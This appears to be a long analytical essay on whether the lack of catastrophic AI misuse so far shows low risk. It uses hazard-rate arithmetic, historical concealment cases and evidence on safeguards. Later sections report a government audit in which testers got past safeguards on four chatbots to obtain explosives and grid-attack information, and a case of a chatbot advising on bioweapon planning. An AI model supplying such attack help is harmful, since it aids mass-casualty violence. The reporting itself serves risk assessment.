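The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the cost fell sharply. In September, Hutchins had estimated that each successful Mythos break-in cost between $8,000 and $42,000, and had pointed out that a criminal could hire several people for that. Three months later, a newer model was beating a harder network for roughly a fiftieth of the lower figure.

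OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra only about two weeks before AISI published these results, so as of 5 December, the most capable public model has a clean record of less than three weeks. Mythos has a clean record of eight months, but Anthropic restricted access to it, so few attackers could have used it.

Open-weight models with abilities similar to those of Mythos may have been available for less time than it appears. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold as Mythos. But Epoch AI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which is March or April if counted back from mid-October, so it may have been slightly behind Mythos. In July, AISI had warned that the gap it measured between open-weight and closed models did not predict when open-weight models would match the large jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

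GLM-5.3 is still a capable tool for attackers. Browser makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

Open-weight models were further behind at planning attacks on industrial systems, a skill more relevant to a national disaster. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan attacks. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that three of the models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while the best open-weight model succeeded in 36%. Planning an attack is also much easier than carrying it out on unfamiliar equipment.

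Gyges was optimistic after a little over six months without a disaster. The Slammer worm appeared about six months after the method of exploiting the flaw it used became public.

### A hazard that rises

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year. If that chance is rising, the early years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence that the risk is low now, and a delay before attackers use new models weakens that evidence further.

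The hazard rate is the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. Suppose that today's models will cause 0.2 catastrophes a year once attackers have learned to use them, that this figure has doubled every year, and that attackers take a year to learn. Today's hazard rate then comes from last year's models and is 0.1 a year. A year ago it was 0.05, and three years ago it was 0.0125.

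To get the expected number of catastrophes over the three years, we add up the hazard rate at every moment. For a rate that doubles smoothly each year, the sum is

0.1 × (1 − 1/8) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.13

The chance of seeing none is e^−0.13, or about 88%. If the rate had been 0.2 a year throughout, with no lag, the expected number would be 0.6 and the chance of seeing none would be 55%.

The last column of the table shows how much three years without catastrophic misuse would change the beliefs of someone who initially thought the stated risk and zero risk were equally likely.

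| Assumption about the risk | Expected catastrophes in three years | Chance of a clean record | Belief in this risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year throughout, no lag | 0.60 | 55% | 35% |
| Doubling yearly to 0.2 today, no lag | 0.25 | 78% | 44% |
| Doubling yearly to 0.2, one-year lag | 0.13 | 88% | 47% |
| Doubling every 5.7 months to 0.2, one-year lag | 0.03 | 97% | 49% |

The 5.7 months in the last row comes from a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. The hazard rate may not rise as fast as the models' abilities, because defenders use the same models and an attacker who can complete a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as likely to cause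 a disaster.

The starting figure of 0.2 is invented for the example, and nothing in the record supports it. But if the risk is rising and attacks are delayed, the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence against that figure.

However, a forecast of rising risk soon becomes much easier to test. If the risk doubles yearly and the lag is one year, the expected number of catastrophes over the next three years is about one, and the chance of another clean record is only 36%. After less than four and a half more clean years, the evidence would favour no risk over this forecast by 20 to 1. Reaching the same ratio against a forecast of a constant 0.2 catastrophes a year would take another 12 years. So if someone explains the quiet years by saying that the danger is growing fast, a few more quiet years could be strong evidence against that claim.

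### The case for lasting obstacles

The other explanation is that something besides attackers' lack of time has prevented catastrophic AI misuse and will continue to prevent it. Three arguments for this view come from data on software flaws, the economics of crime and the history of technology.

#### Flaws that attackers leave alone

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but attackers have not exploited many more of them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's report on its own data, covers 1,061 flaws publicly credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws in that period. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws rose 45% over the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much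 as in 2024 and 2025.

If a shortage of flaws had been limiting attackers, this large increase in new ones should have led to many more attacks. Garrity's figures suggest that attackers already had more flaws than they could use, and that something else limits them, such as staff, money or the number of victims worth robbing. Garrity concludes that AI's effect has been real but modest and that people have exaggerated the danger.

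One weakness of the data as a test of what attackers can do with AI is that the 1,061 flaws are ones that someone reported and took credit for. An attacker who found a flaw with AI would keep it secret, so it would not appear on the list.

The second weakness is that the half-year barely covers the largest AI programmes for finding flaws, which began only in April and May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). When the period ended, many of the flaws were less than 80 days old, which is VulnCheck's median delay. Garrity also says that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up. Of the 1,611 findings by Anthropic's models that Garrity was tracking, only 27 had a patch by 21 July (Garrity, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). Anyone whose model can find the unpatched flaws again could still exploit them.

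Attackers can also quickly increase their use of new flaws. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

#### Criminals who have no need of AI

Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, thinks people overestimate AI because they don't know how much criminals had already automated. Worms spread without human help in 1988. Today criminals can rent malware, buy stolen access to company networks and pay someone else to send their phishing emails. These services are usually cheaper and better than anything a gang could build with AI. Ransomware gangs still do some of the work by hand inside a network, but Hutchins believes they could have automated most of that with a simple script. They haven't done so because their attacks already succeed without it.

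This is a good explanation of why attackers were slow to adopt AI, but it doesn't imply that they will stay slow. Criminals who buy whatever is cheap and good enough will buy AI tools when those become cheap and good enough. Hutchins wrote in September that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was describing a marked rise. It attributed the rise largely to ready-made attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Hutchins says criminals prefer this kind of packaged product.

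His argument is stronger for catastrophes. If criminals mainly want money, better tools will help them rob more companies, but causing a national disaster would bring them little profit and a lot of police attention. A state or terrorist group with other aims would not have that reason for restraint.

#### Slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument that AI will bring change slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from the diffusion, or wider adoption, of those products. They expect diffusion to take decades, because people and organisations can change their habits only so fast. Their best-known example is electricity, from which factories gained little for almost 40 years because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise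 the work.

Criminals avoid some of the delays that companies face in adopting a new tool, because they ignore regulators and don't need to prove that the tool is safe. Hackers took up ARTEX within weeks of its release, and even Boko Haram organised itself to use chatbots. Someone planning a biological attack would face more of the obstacles that slow honest users, including the need for equipment and training and the time experiments take.

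Electricity was slow to transform factories, but it eventually did. If AI misuse follows the same path, we should expect a quiet start whether or not disasters come later. A sceptic who explains the first few years by slow diffusion therefore can't also treat them as strong evidence that the risk will stay low.

### Telling delay from lasting obstacles

Both explanations predict few serious attacks at first, but they differ on what should happen as models spread and attackers gain experience. If attacks are only delayed, they should increase some months after a capability becomes widely available, and attackers should gradually get further. If the obstacles are lasting, attackers should keep failing at the same point even with much better models.

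Britain provides the clearest example of this delay so far. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise, which it dated to September. Anyone who had taken the lack of a rise over the summer as proof of lasting obstacles would have been wrong, at least about ordinary attacks.

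But these were still the same kinds of attacks as before. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that basic security could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The AI frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can spot them easily, though the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier. This pattern is consistent with a short delay before AI is used in common attacks and a longer delay, or a lasting obstacle, before it is used in disastrous ones.

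Several observations could distinguish these two possibilities before a disaster happens. One is whether attackers who reach the controls of a power or water system can disrupt it. The Swiss break-ins don't settle this, because nobody knows whether the attackers tried. If groups that clearly want to do damage keep getting in but failing to disrupt anything, even with models that can plan the whole attack, that would be good evidence of a lasting obstacle.

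Another test is to use VulnCheck's list to compare AI-found flaws with other flaws of the same age. The count of 14 will probably rise even if AI changes nothing, because attackers often turn to a flaw more than a year after its publication. But if attackers exploit a growing share of the AI-found flaws and not of the others, the July figure was low partly because attackers had not yet had time to use them. A similar test with flaws that attackers themselves found would be more informative, but investigators would have to work out how the attackers found them.

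In biology, researchers can repeat the laboratory trials with newer models. If beginners can then finish the core tasks that beginners in the Active Site trial did not, lack of help was part of the obstacle, and better models are removing it. If they still fail at the lab work, the practical barrier looks more durable. Neither result would show whether people who could carry out an attack would want to.

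### When an appeal to delay expires

"Not enough time has passed" is a reasonable reply to a short record without catastrophic misuse, but people could give it indefinitely. To make it testable, they have to name a capability, say when attackers could first get it, and set a definite period in which they expect attackers to use it. After that period, further years without catastrophic misuse count fully against the forecast.

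In tests in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it could break into a well-defended network without human help. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability by about the middle of 2027. If we allow attackers another year to learn how to use it, then after the middle of 2028 someone who predicted disasters from this capability could no longer blame delay for their absence. If open-weight models take longer to catch up, that date should be later, but only by as much as tests of those models justify.

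Appealing to this delay becomes evasive when someone keeps changing which capability they are worried about. Every few months there is a new model with only a few weeks of history, so a person who always points to the latest one never has to accept that an earlier fear was mistaken. They can fairly say that the newest model is untested, as long as they also acknowledge what they said about the previous one.

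Some officials have made forecasts with dates specific enough to test. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A quiet 2027 would be evidence against the warning, though not proof that it was wrong, because he called the rise only a real prospect. NCSC's *Cyber chief* reports that AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure are expected within two years, by November 2028. A single attack far short of a national disaster could fulfil that forecast.

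The allowance for this delay has to be longer for biological attacks, perhaps two or three years after models can reliably guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Even after that period, Righetti's central estimate of the risk with AI's help implies about a 90% chance of ten years without such an attack.

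## Attackers who have reasons to stay hidden

Delay can explain why an attack has not come yet, but concealment is a reason to doubt premise 3, which says that we would know if catastrophic misuse had happened.

An attacker can hide the preparation, the attack itself, or AI's part in it. Hiding the attack or AI's part in it casts doubt directly on premise 3. Hiding the preparation does not, because an unused weapon is not an event the record could have missed. It casts doubt on premise 4 instead, because people who are waiting for conditions to change may already be able to cause a catastrophe.

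### Outbreaks with a hidden cause

Mass casualties are hard to hide because hospitals fill up. But if the attacker used a disease, people may not realize that somebody caused the outbreak.

In September 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars with Salmonella in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. The outbreak came in two waves and made 751 people ill, though none died. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* describes clues that look obvious now. The restaurants shared one unusual strain, which pointed to a single source, yet the contaminated food differed from place to place. One restaurant had contaminated blue cheese dressing, although the dry mix used to make it was clean, while others had contaminated lettuce or potato salad.

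Health officials did not recognise the outbreak as deliberate until about a year later. By then the commune was falling apart, Rajneesh had publicly accused his former aides, and investigators had found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. If the group had stayed united, officials might never have learned the cause. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) presents the case as an example of how hard such outbreaks are to investigate.

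The 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk was an accident, but officials disguised its cause for years. Spores escaped from a military microbiology facility and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. US agencies suspected a leak, and reports reached the Western press early in 1980. Two Soviet doctors still presented the official account in the United States in 1988, with a count of 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that those of them who attended found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

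In May 1992 the Russian press quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. Meselson and colleagues began work in the city the next month. They interviewed relatives and survivors and worked out where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April 1979. Sixty of them had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that strip on 2 April, just before people began to fall ill.

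Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced the bacterium from the tissue of two victims and found what looked like a natural Russian strain, with no sign of genetic engineering, so the bacterium alone would not have revealed the outbreak's source. The death toll is also still uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites estimates from 66 to a thousand and reports that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records.

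Few attackers could manage a cover-up like this one, which required control of the police, the hospitals and the press, so the Oregon case is a better guide to what a small group can hide. Both outbreaks were also far smaller than an epidemic, which would attract many more investigators. Even then, investigators might not find the cause, since scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began.

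### AI's part in an attack

Even when an attack is clearly deliberate, AI's part in it can go unnoticed. Investigators usually learn that AI was used from a seized phone, the logs of the company that runs the model, or traces in the attacker's code. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a home computer and then destroys the computer may leave none of this evidence.

Elaborate malware used to come mostly from well-funded teams, so an attack's sophistication was a clue to who was responsible. Anthropic's investigators now say that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, because AI lets individuals do what once took a group. This also makes it easier to mistake an AI-assisted attack for the work of human experts. Anthropic could read in its logs what the biologists in its five cases had typed, but it could not tell whether they meant harm.

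However, hidden use of AI can make the record misleading only if it contributed to a catastrophe. The public record since 2023 contains no epidemic known to be deliberate and no cyberattack as damaging as NotPetya, with or without AI. For these kinds of disasters, premise 3 mostly requires that we would notice the disaster and recognize that somebody caused it. The premise is much weaker for bombings and massacres, where AI may have helped without anyone recording it, as may have happened in northeast Nigeria.

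### Counting only what comes to light

The detection probability, d, is the chance that an event, and AI's part in it, becomes publicly known. Suppose catastrophes occur at a hazard rate of h a year and each one comes to light with probability d, independently of the others. Known catastrophes then occur at a rate of h × d a year, and the chance of observing none in T years is

exp(−hdT)

If there is an average of one catastrophe a year and every one comes to light, the chance of observing none in three years is e^−3, or about 5%. If only one in five comes to light, the chance is e^−0.6, or about 55%.

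The table uses the same rate and period. The third column gives likelihood ratios.

| Share of events that come to light | Chance of observing none | Evidence for zero risk over one event a year | Upper 95% bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 20 to 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 9% | 11 to 1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22% | 4.5 to 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 55% | 1.8 to 1 | 5 |

Because d and T are multiplied together, hiding events has the same effect as shortening the record. If only one event in five is discovered, a three-year record provides about as much evidence as a seven-month record in which every event is discovered.

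For a disguised attack, d is the chance that the attack is noticed, multiplied by the chance that investigators then recognise it as deliberate and the chance that they then find AI's part in it. For an engineered epidemic, illustrative guesses might be 100%, 80% and 50%, which make d 40% and the chance of observing nothing about 30%. So a disaster that nobody could overlook might still be missing from the count of AI misuse.

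Concealment makes less difference when the suspected risk is low. If catastrophes happen once a century on average and attackers hide four in five of them, the chance of three years without a known catastrophe rises only from 97% to 99.4%.

The formula also assumes that events are discovered immediately. If discovery always took a year, as it did in Oregon, a three-year record would cover only two years of events. At a rate of one event a year, the chance of observing none would then rise from 5% to about 14%.

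### Who gains from silence

How much silence tells us depends on what the attacker wants.

#### Spies

Spies want lasting access, which they usually lose when the victim finds out. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated took over WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that the owners would not notice it copying their conversations. Some of its malware also blocked security updates on victims' computers. A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence of how often spies break in. This gap in the evidence matters less for catastrophes, because a spy who blacked out a city would probably lose access too.

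#### States preparing for a crisis

A state may break into a power company so that it can cut the electricity during a war, and until then it has strong reason to stay hidden and do no damage. The best-documented example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory from early 2024, confirms that the group broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt them, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage.

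Volt Typhoon kept access to some networks for at least five years. It mostly used administrative tools already on the victims' computers, which attract less attention than malware, and it deleted selected logs. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. Once inside, it did little except explore and return to check that the stolen passwords still worked. In one confirmed case, it reached a control system and could have moved on to another.

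Investigators uncovered all this slowly. According to Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, Microsoft had only medium confidence in May 2023 that the group was preparing for disruption. In early 2024, the US authorities broke up a network of hijacked devices that the group was hiding behind, but it was already using another method, which researchers at Black Lotus Labs made public only in October 2026. Kapko (2026) explains in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the group could link hijacked routers and other devices into a new chain in under two minutes. It used each chain for about four hours on average before taking it apart. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims and warn that their findings are incomplete. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources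 who say that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

None of these accounts says AI played a part in the campaign, and the advisory describes people typing commands by hand. But a state with AI tools would have the same reason to wait. It would also have reason to save any unknown software flaws that AI found, because using a flaw can reveal it. The National Security Agency reportedly saved the flaw that EternalBlue exploits.

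The absence of disruptive attacks in peacetime is therefore almost no evidence about whether China could disrupt American infrastructure, because China would probably have held back even if it could. It does suggest that the risk is low in peacetime. In *The Cyber Gap* (September 2026), Ferren, Segal and Doshi describe China's hacking apparatus as built for leverage in peacetime and havoc in a conflict. No such conflict has happened yet, so the record doesn't cover the circumstances that worry them.

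#### State weapons programmes

A government that has signed a treaty against biological weapons needs to be able to deny making them. The Soviet Union signed one in 1972 and the next year set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop such weapons. Slides published by CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describe how Biopreparat's institutes used layers of cover stories, called legends. The outer legend was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of its work was civilian. Staff with more clearance were told that the rest was defence against biological attack. Only a small group officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, this group had 30 members.

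Even a director could be deceived at first. Vladimir Pasechnik received an unlimited budget and permission to hire 400 scientists for a laboratory that was supposed to do basic research. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he realised the laboratory's real purpose only after it was running. Accounts differ on how many of the others really didn't know. Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's senior scientists, said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand.

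The secrecy worked on foreign governments for a long time, and CISSM counts 18 years of successful cheating. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says that nearly 50 institutes and factories worked under civilian cover, and that the full scale emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Pasechnik was the first of them.

If no government admits to a biological weapons programme that uses AI, that is almost no evidence that such programmes don't exist. A state could run open-weight models on its own computers, and most of the scientists using them might believe they were working on vaccines.

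#### Extortionists

Extortionists have to make themselves known to someone to get paid. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. A gang that shut down a national power grid for money would also have to claim responsibility, so the lack of any such claim is good evidence that no gang has done this. It is weaker evidence about smaller crimes, because a victim who pays quietly may want to hide the attack as much as the gang does. Extortionists also don't have to tell their victims whether they used AI.

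#### Terrorists

Most terrorists want an audience. A successful mass-casualty attack by a group like the Islamic State would probably become public within hours, even if AI's role in it did not, so the absence of such attacks is informative. The Rajneeshees were an exception because they wanted to win an election, and publicity would have ruined the plan. People who want revenge on a particular group, or who intend to strike again, might also keep quiet.

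Failed attacks are easier to miss than successful ones, even when the attackers want attention. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo sprayed liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, and nobody recognised it as an attack at the time. A public list of terrorist attempts is therefore probably much less complete than a list of successful attacks.

### Whether concealment can excuse any record

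A sceptic can object that appealing to hidden attackers makes the warnings impossible to refute. If attackers staying hidden can explain three years without a catastrophe, it can also explain thirty, and the less evidence there is of attackers, the more skilled at hiding they are assumed to be.

Iraq shows how this reasoning can mislead people. Iraq concealed a biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors until 1995. In 2003 the American and British governments argued that it was still hiding banned weapons, even though inspectors had found no stockpiles. After the invasion their own search teams found none either. Iraq's past deception made the suspicion reasonable, but it could not show that the weapons still existed.

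But attackers can't hide everything for ever. Police make arrests. In 2018 German authorities stopped an Islamic State sympathiser who was making ricin, after the CIA tipped them off about an online order for more than 3,000 castor seeds. Members of a group defect or turn on one another, and investigators seize equipment, as they did at the commune in Oregon. Defenders also find old break-ins. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that a campaign discovered in August had gone on for years. Some attackers are careless. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server used in the attacks.

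Concealment can explain why we haven't found one or two well-run plots, but not why we would have found no trace of dozens. Suppose each hidden plot has a 10% chance a year of coming to light. A single plot then has a 73% chance of staying secret for three years, but the chance that 20 independent plots all stay secret that long is about 0.2%.

By this test, the evidence for hidden cyber capabilities is strong, because investigators keep finding old intrusions. In biology, the public record contains almost no arrests or seizures involving AI-assisted attempts at mass casualties. Their scarcity is evidence that there are not many amateur plots, but it is only very weak evidence against a state programme, which might stay hidden for as long as Biopreparat did. Anyone who claims that attackers are hiding, like anyone who claims that attacks are delayed, should make the claim testable by saying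 who is hiding, what they gain from it, and which traces should turn up by when.

Finding a hidden capability would still not show that anyone will use it. Biopreparat developed weapons for nearly two decades, and there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union ever attacked anyone with them. Volt Typhoon has had access to American infrastructure for years without causing a known disaster. In both cases the government may have been deterred, seen no advantage in attacking, or been waiting for a war. Unused capability is a good reason to be less sure that the risk is low, but a high estimate of the risk also needs evidence about what would make those who have the capability use it.

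## Whether safeguards explain the record

Premise 4 assumes that the conditions behind the record will continue. Those conditions may include safeguards, the measures that developers and defenders use to block, detect or limit misuse.

### Low danger, protection or luck

A clean record has three possible explanations. The danger may be low, so that hardly anyone would cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to stop them. The danger may be high, but safeguards stop most of it. Or the danger may be high and the safeguards useless, and we have been lucky. The table lists an invented rate of catastrophes for each explanation and the resulting chance of three clean years.

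| Explanation | Catastrophes a year without safeguards | Catastrophes a year with safeguards | Chance of three clean years without safeguards | Chance of three clean years with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 86% | 86% |
| Protection | 0.5 | 0.05 | 22% | 86% |
| Luck | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% | 22% |

Someone who began by thinking luck, low danger and protection equally likely would, after three clean years with safeguards in place, put luck at about 11% and the other two at about 44% each. More clean years would make luck less likely, but they would never distinguish low danger from protection, because we would expect the same record under either while the safeguards stay in place. The two explanations differ only in what would happen if the safeguards were removed.

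The record is therefore direct evidence only about the risk with safeguards. If safeguards stop a share s of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, then

risk without safeguards = risk with safeguards ÷ (1 − s)

If safeguards prevent 90% of catastrophes (s = 90%), the risk without them is ten times as high. Three years without a catastrophe imply an upper bound of about one a year with safeguards, so the upper bound without them would be about ten a year.

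Anyone who proposes to drop safeguards needs an estimate of the risk without them, and has to get s from somewhere other than the record. For a proposal to add safeguards, the relevant risk is what remains with the existing ones, since a new safeguard can't remove more than that. A clean record is evidence about this remaining risk, so it supports a sceptic's argument against new rules better than an argument for repealing old ones.

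The reasons for a low risk estimate matter because they show what could change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, put the risk that its models would help small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon at "very low but not negligible". This estimate was for the models with their protections in place, and the company said its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had a high level of biology and chemistry knowledge. Anthropic also thought the risk from entirely new weapons was low, though with substantial uncertainty, mainly because the model could not yet help enough. Removing the filters would therefore undermine the first estimate more than the second, while a more capable model could make the second wrong even with every filter in place.

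Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its models add to what other companies' models already allow and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. One company dropping its safeguards might add little danger if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, but the whole industry dropping them could add a lot.

### The year-2000 problem

Successful preparation can make a danger look imaginary afterwards. This is called the preparedness paradox, and its standard example is the year-2000 problem. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would have treated 2000 as 1900. People feared failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing software, about $100 billion of it in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000,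 and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

The programmers answered, with good reason, that they had found and fixed real faults. Some of the faults they missed did harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and sent more than 150 of them wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome.

However, Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain, and they also had few serious problems. Many small businesses and schools in the better-prepared countries had done little too, and they had few problems. If the repairs had been the main reason so little went wrong, the unprepared should have had visibly more trouble. This is evidence that the danger was smaller than many people had feared, or at least that people could fix most faults after they appeared.

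The comparison is imperfect because less-prepared countries often used software that American companies had already repaired. Some also depended less on computers, and some did a good deal of repair work in the last few months. My guess is that the repairs to large banking and billing systems were necessary and that much of the rest was not. The quiet New Year alone could not have shown how much of the work was necessary. Comparing places that had prepared with places that had not did help, and judging AI safeguards requires a similar comparison.

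### The protections in force

The strictest protections against misuse apply to biology. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, while its weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had lighter ones. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the stricter protections as a precaution, because the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic science education to develop biological weapons. Separate programs called classifiers check users' questions and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous biological content. By early 2026 Anthropic was also paying outsiders to look for weaknesses in the classifiers, vetting users who needed an exemption, and guarding against theft of the model.

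OpenAI built a similar system for ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks by itself. According to *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the company sorts biological content into three levels. The system immediately blocks requests with no legitimate purpose, usually gives only general answers when the information has scientific uses but could be dangerous, and allows basic explanations.

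Companies also ban accounts. Anthropic disrupted every operation in its September 2026 case studies and shared what it learned with the authorities and other companies where it saw fit. But a ban comes after at least some misuse, and banning the Yemeni group will not have ended its rocket programme. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says the safeguards on Mythos greatly reduced that model's ability to help with such hacking. That may be right, but few people had access to Mythos, and the company can't count misuse it failed to notice.

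Anthropic's main safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview was to withhold it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The head start helped only as far as repairs kept up with discoveries, and by late July very few of the flaws Garrity was tracking had a patch.

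Tests with the safeguards switched off come closer to measuring what the safeguards add. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. The Active Site trial, which also had the filters off, found no significant help with laboratory work. The trials suggest that in 2025 the biological safeguards were blocking real help with planning, but that planning was not the only obstacle. It seems unlikely that safeguards alone were preventing a large number of biological attacks that year.

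### How well the protections hold

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, made public on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible information for an attack in under 12 hours. Two helped with explosives meant to cause mass casualties and two with attacks on the electricity grid. The safeguards responded every time with refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, but the testers got past them. GAO checked the results through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It found that the information was not new, but the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

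The GAO test counts against the view that safeguards explain the record, at least for explosives and the grid. If determined testers could get past the safeguards on all four platforms, determined attackers probably could too, and safeguards this weak can't be the main reason nobody has carried out such an attack. A sceptic may fairly conclude that something else is holding attackers back, such as a lack of motive or the difficulty of carrying out a plan.

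But the test didn't cover biology, where the companies have put their strictest protections. Government testers also had no reason to fear the police. Some real plotters may give up when a company suspends their account, because they fear it has also reported them. Safeguards can reduce the number of attacks this way even if everyone who persists gets through.

Biological safeguards have sometimes failed too. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that a chatbot told the Stanford microbiologist David Relman how to plan a massacre when he tested it for its developer in the summer of 2025. The test took place before the product's release, so it is poor evidence about what the public could get. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied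 that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. One expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence", while others said that an attack would still take a lot of expertise.

The companies' reply limits how much credit they can claim for the clean record. If the answers that get through are harmless because anyone could find them, then blocking the same answers prevents little harm. The companies can claim credit only for blocking help that goes beyond what is public.

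### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The closest parallel to the year-2000 problem in AI-assisted hacking came in October 2026. Researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, to run malicious code on a server without logging in. News of them leaked before a fix was ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects that day's warnings, including advice to consider taking services offline until they could be repaired. The PHP team released emergency patches on 21 October. Many sites limited access or went into maintenance mode, and some Japanese banks went offline.

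Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 October, in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. CrowdSec, a security company with sensors in 73 countries, counted 1,187 internet addresses making such attempts in the first five days (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). A steady 130 or so new addresses appeared each day from Friday to Sunday, whereas a spreading attack would have produced a steep rise. By 26 October there was still no mass exploitation.

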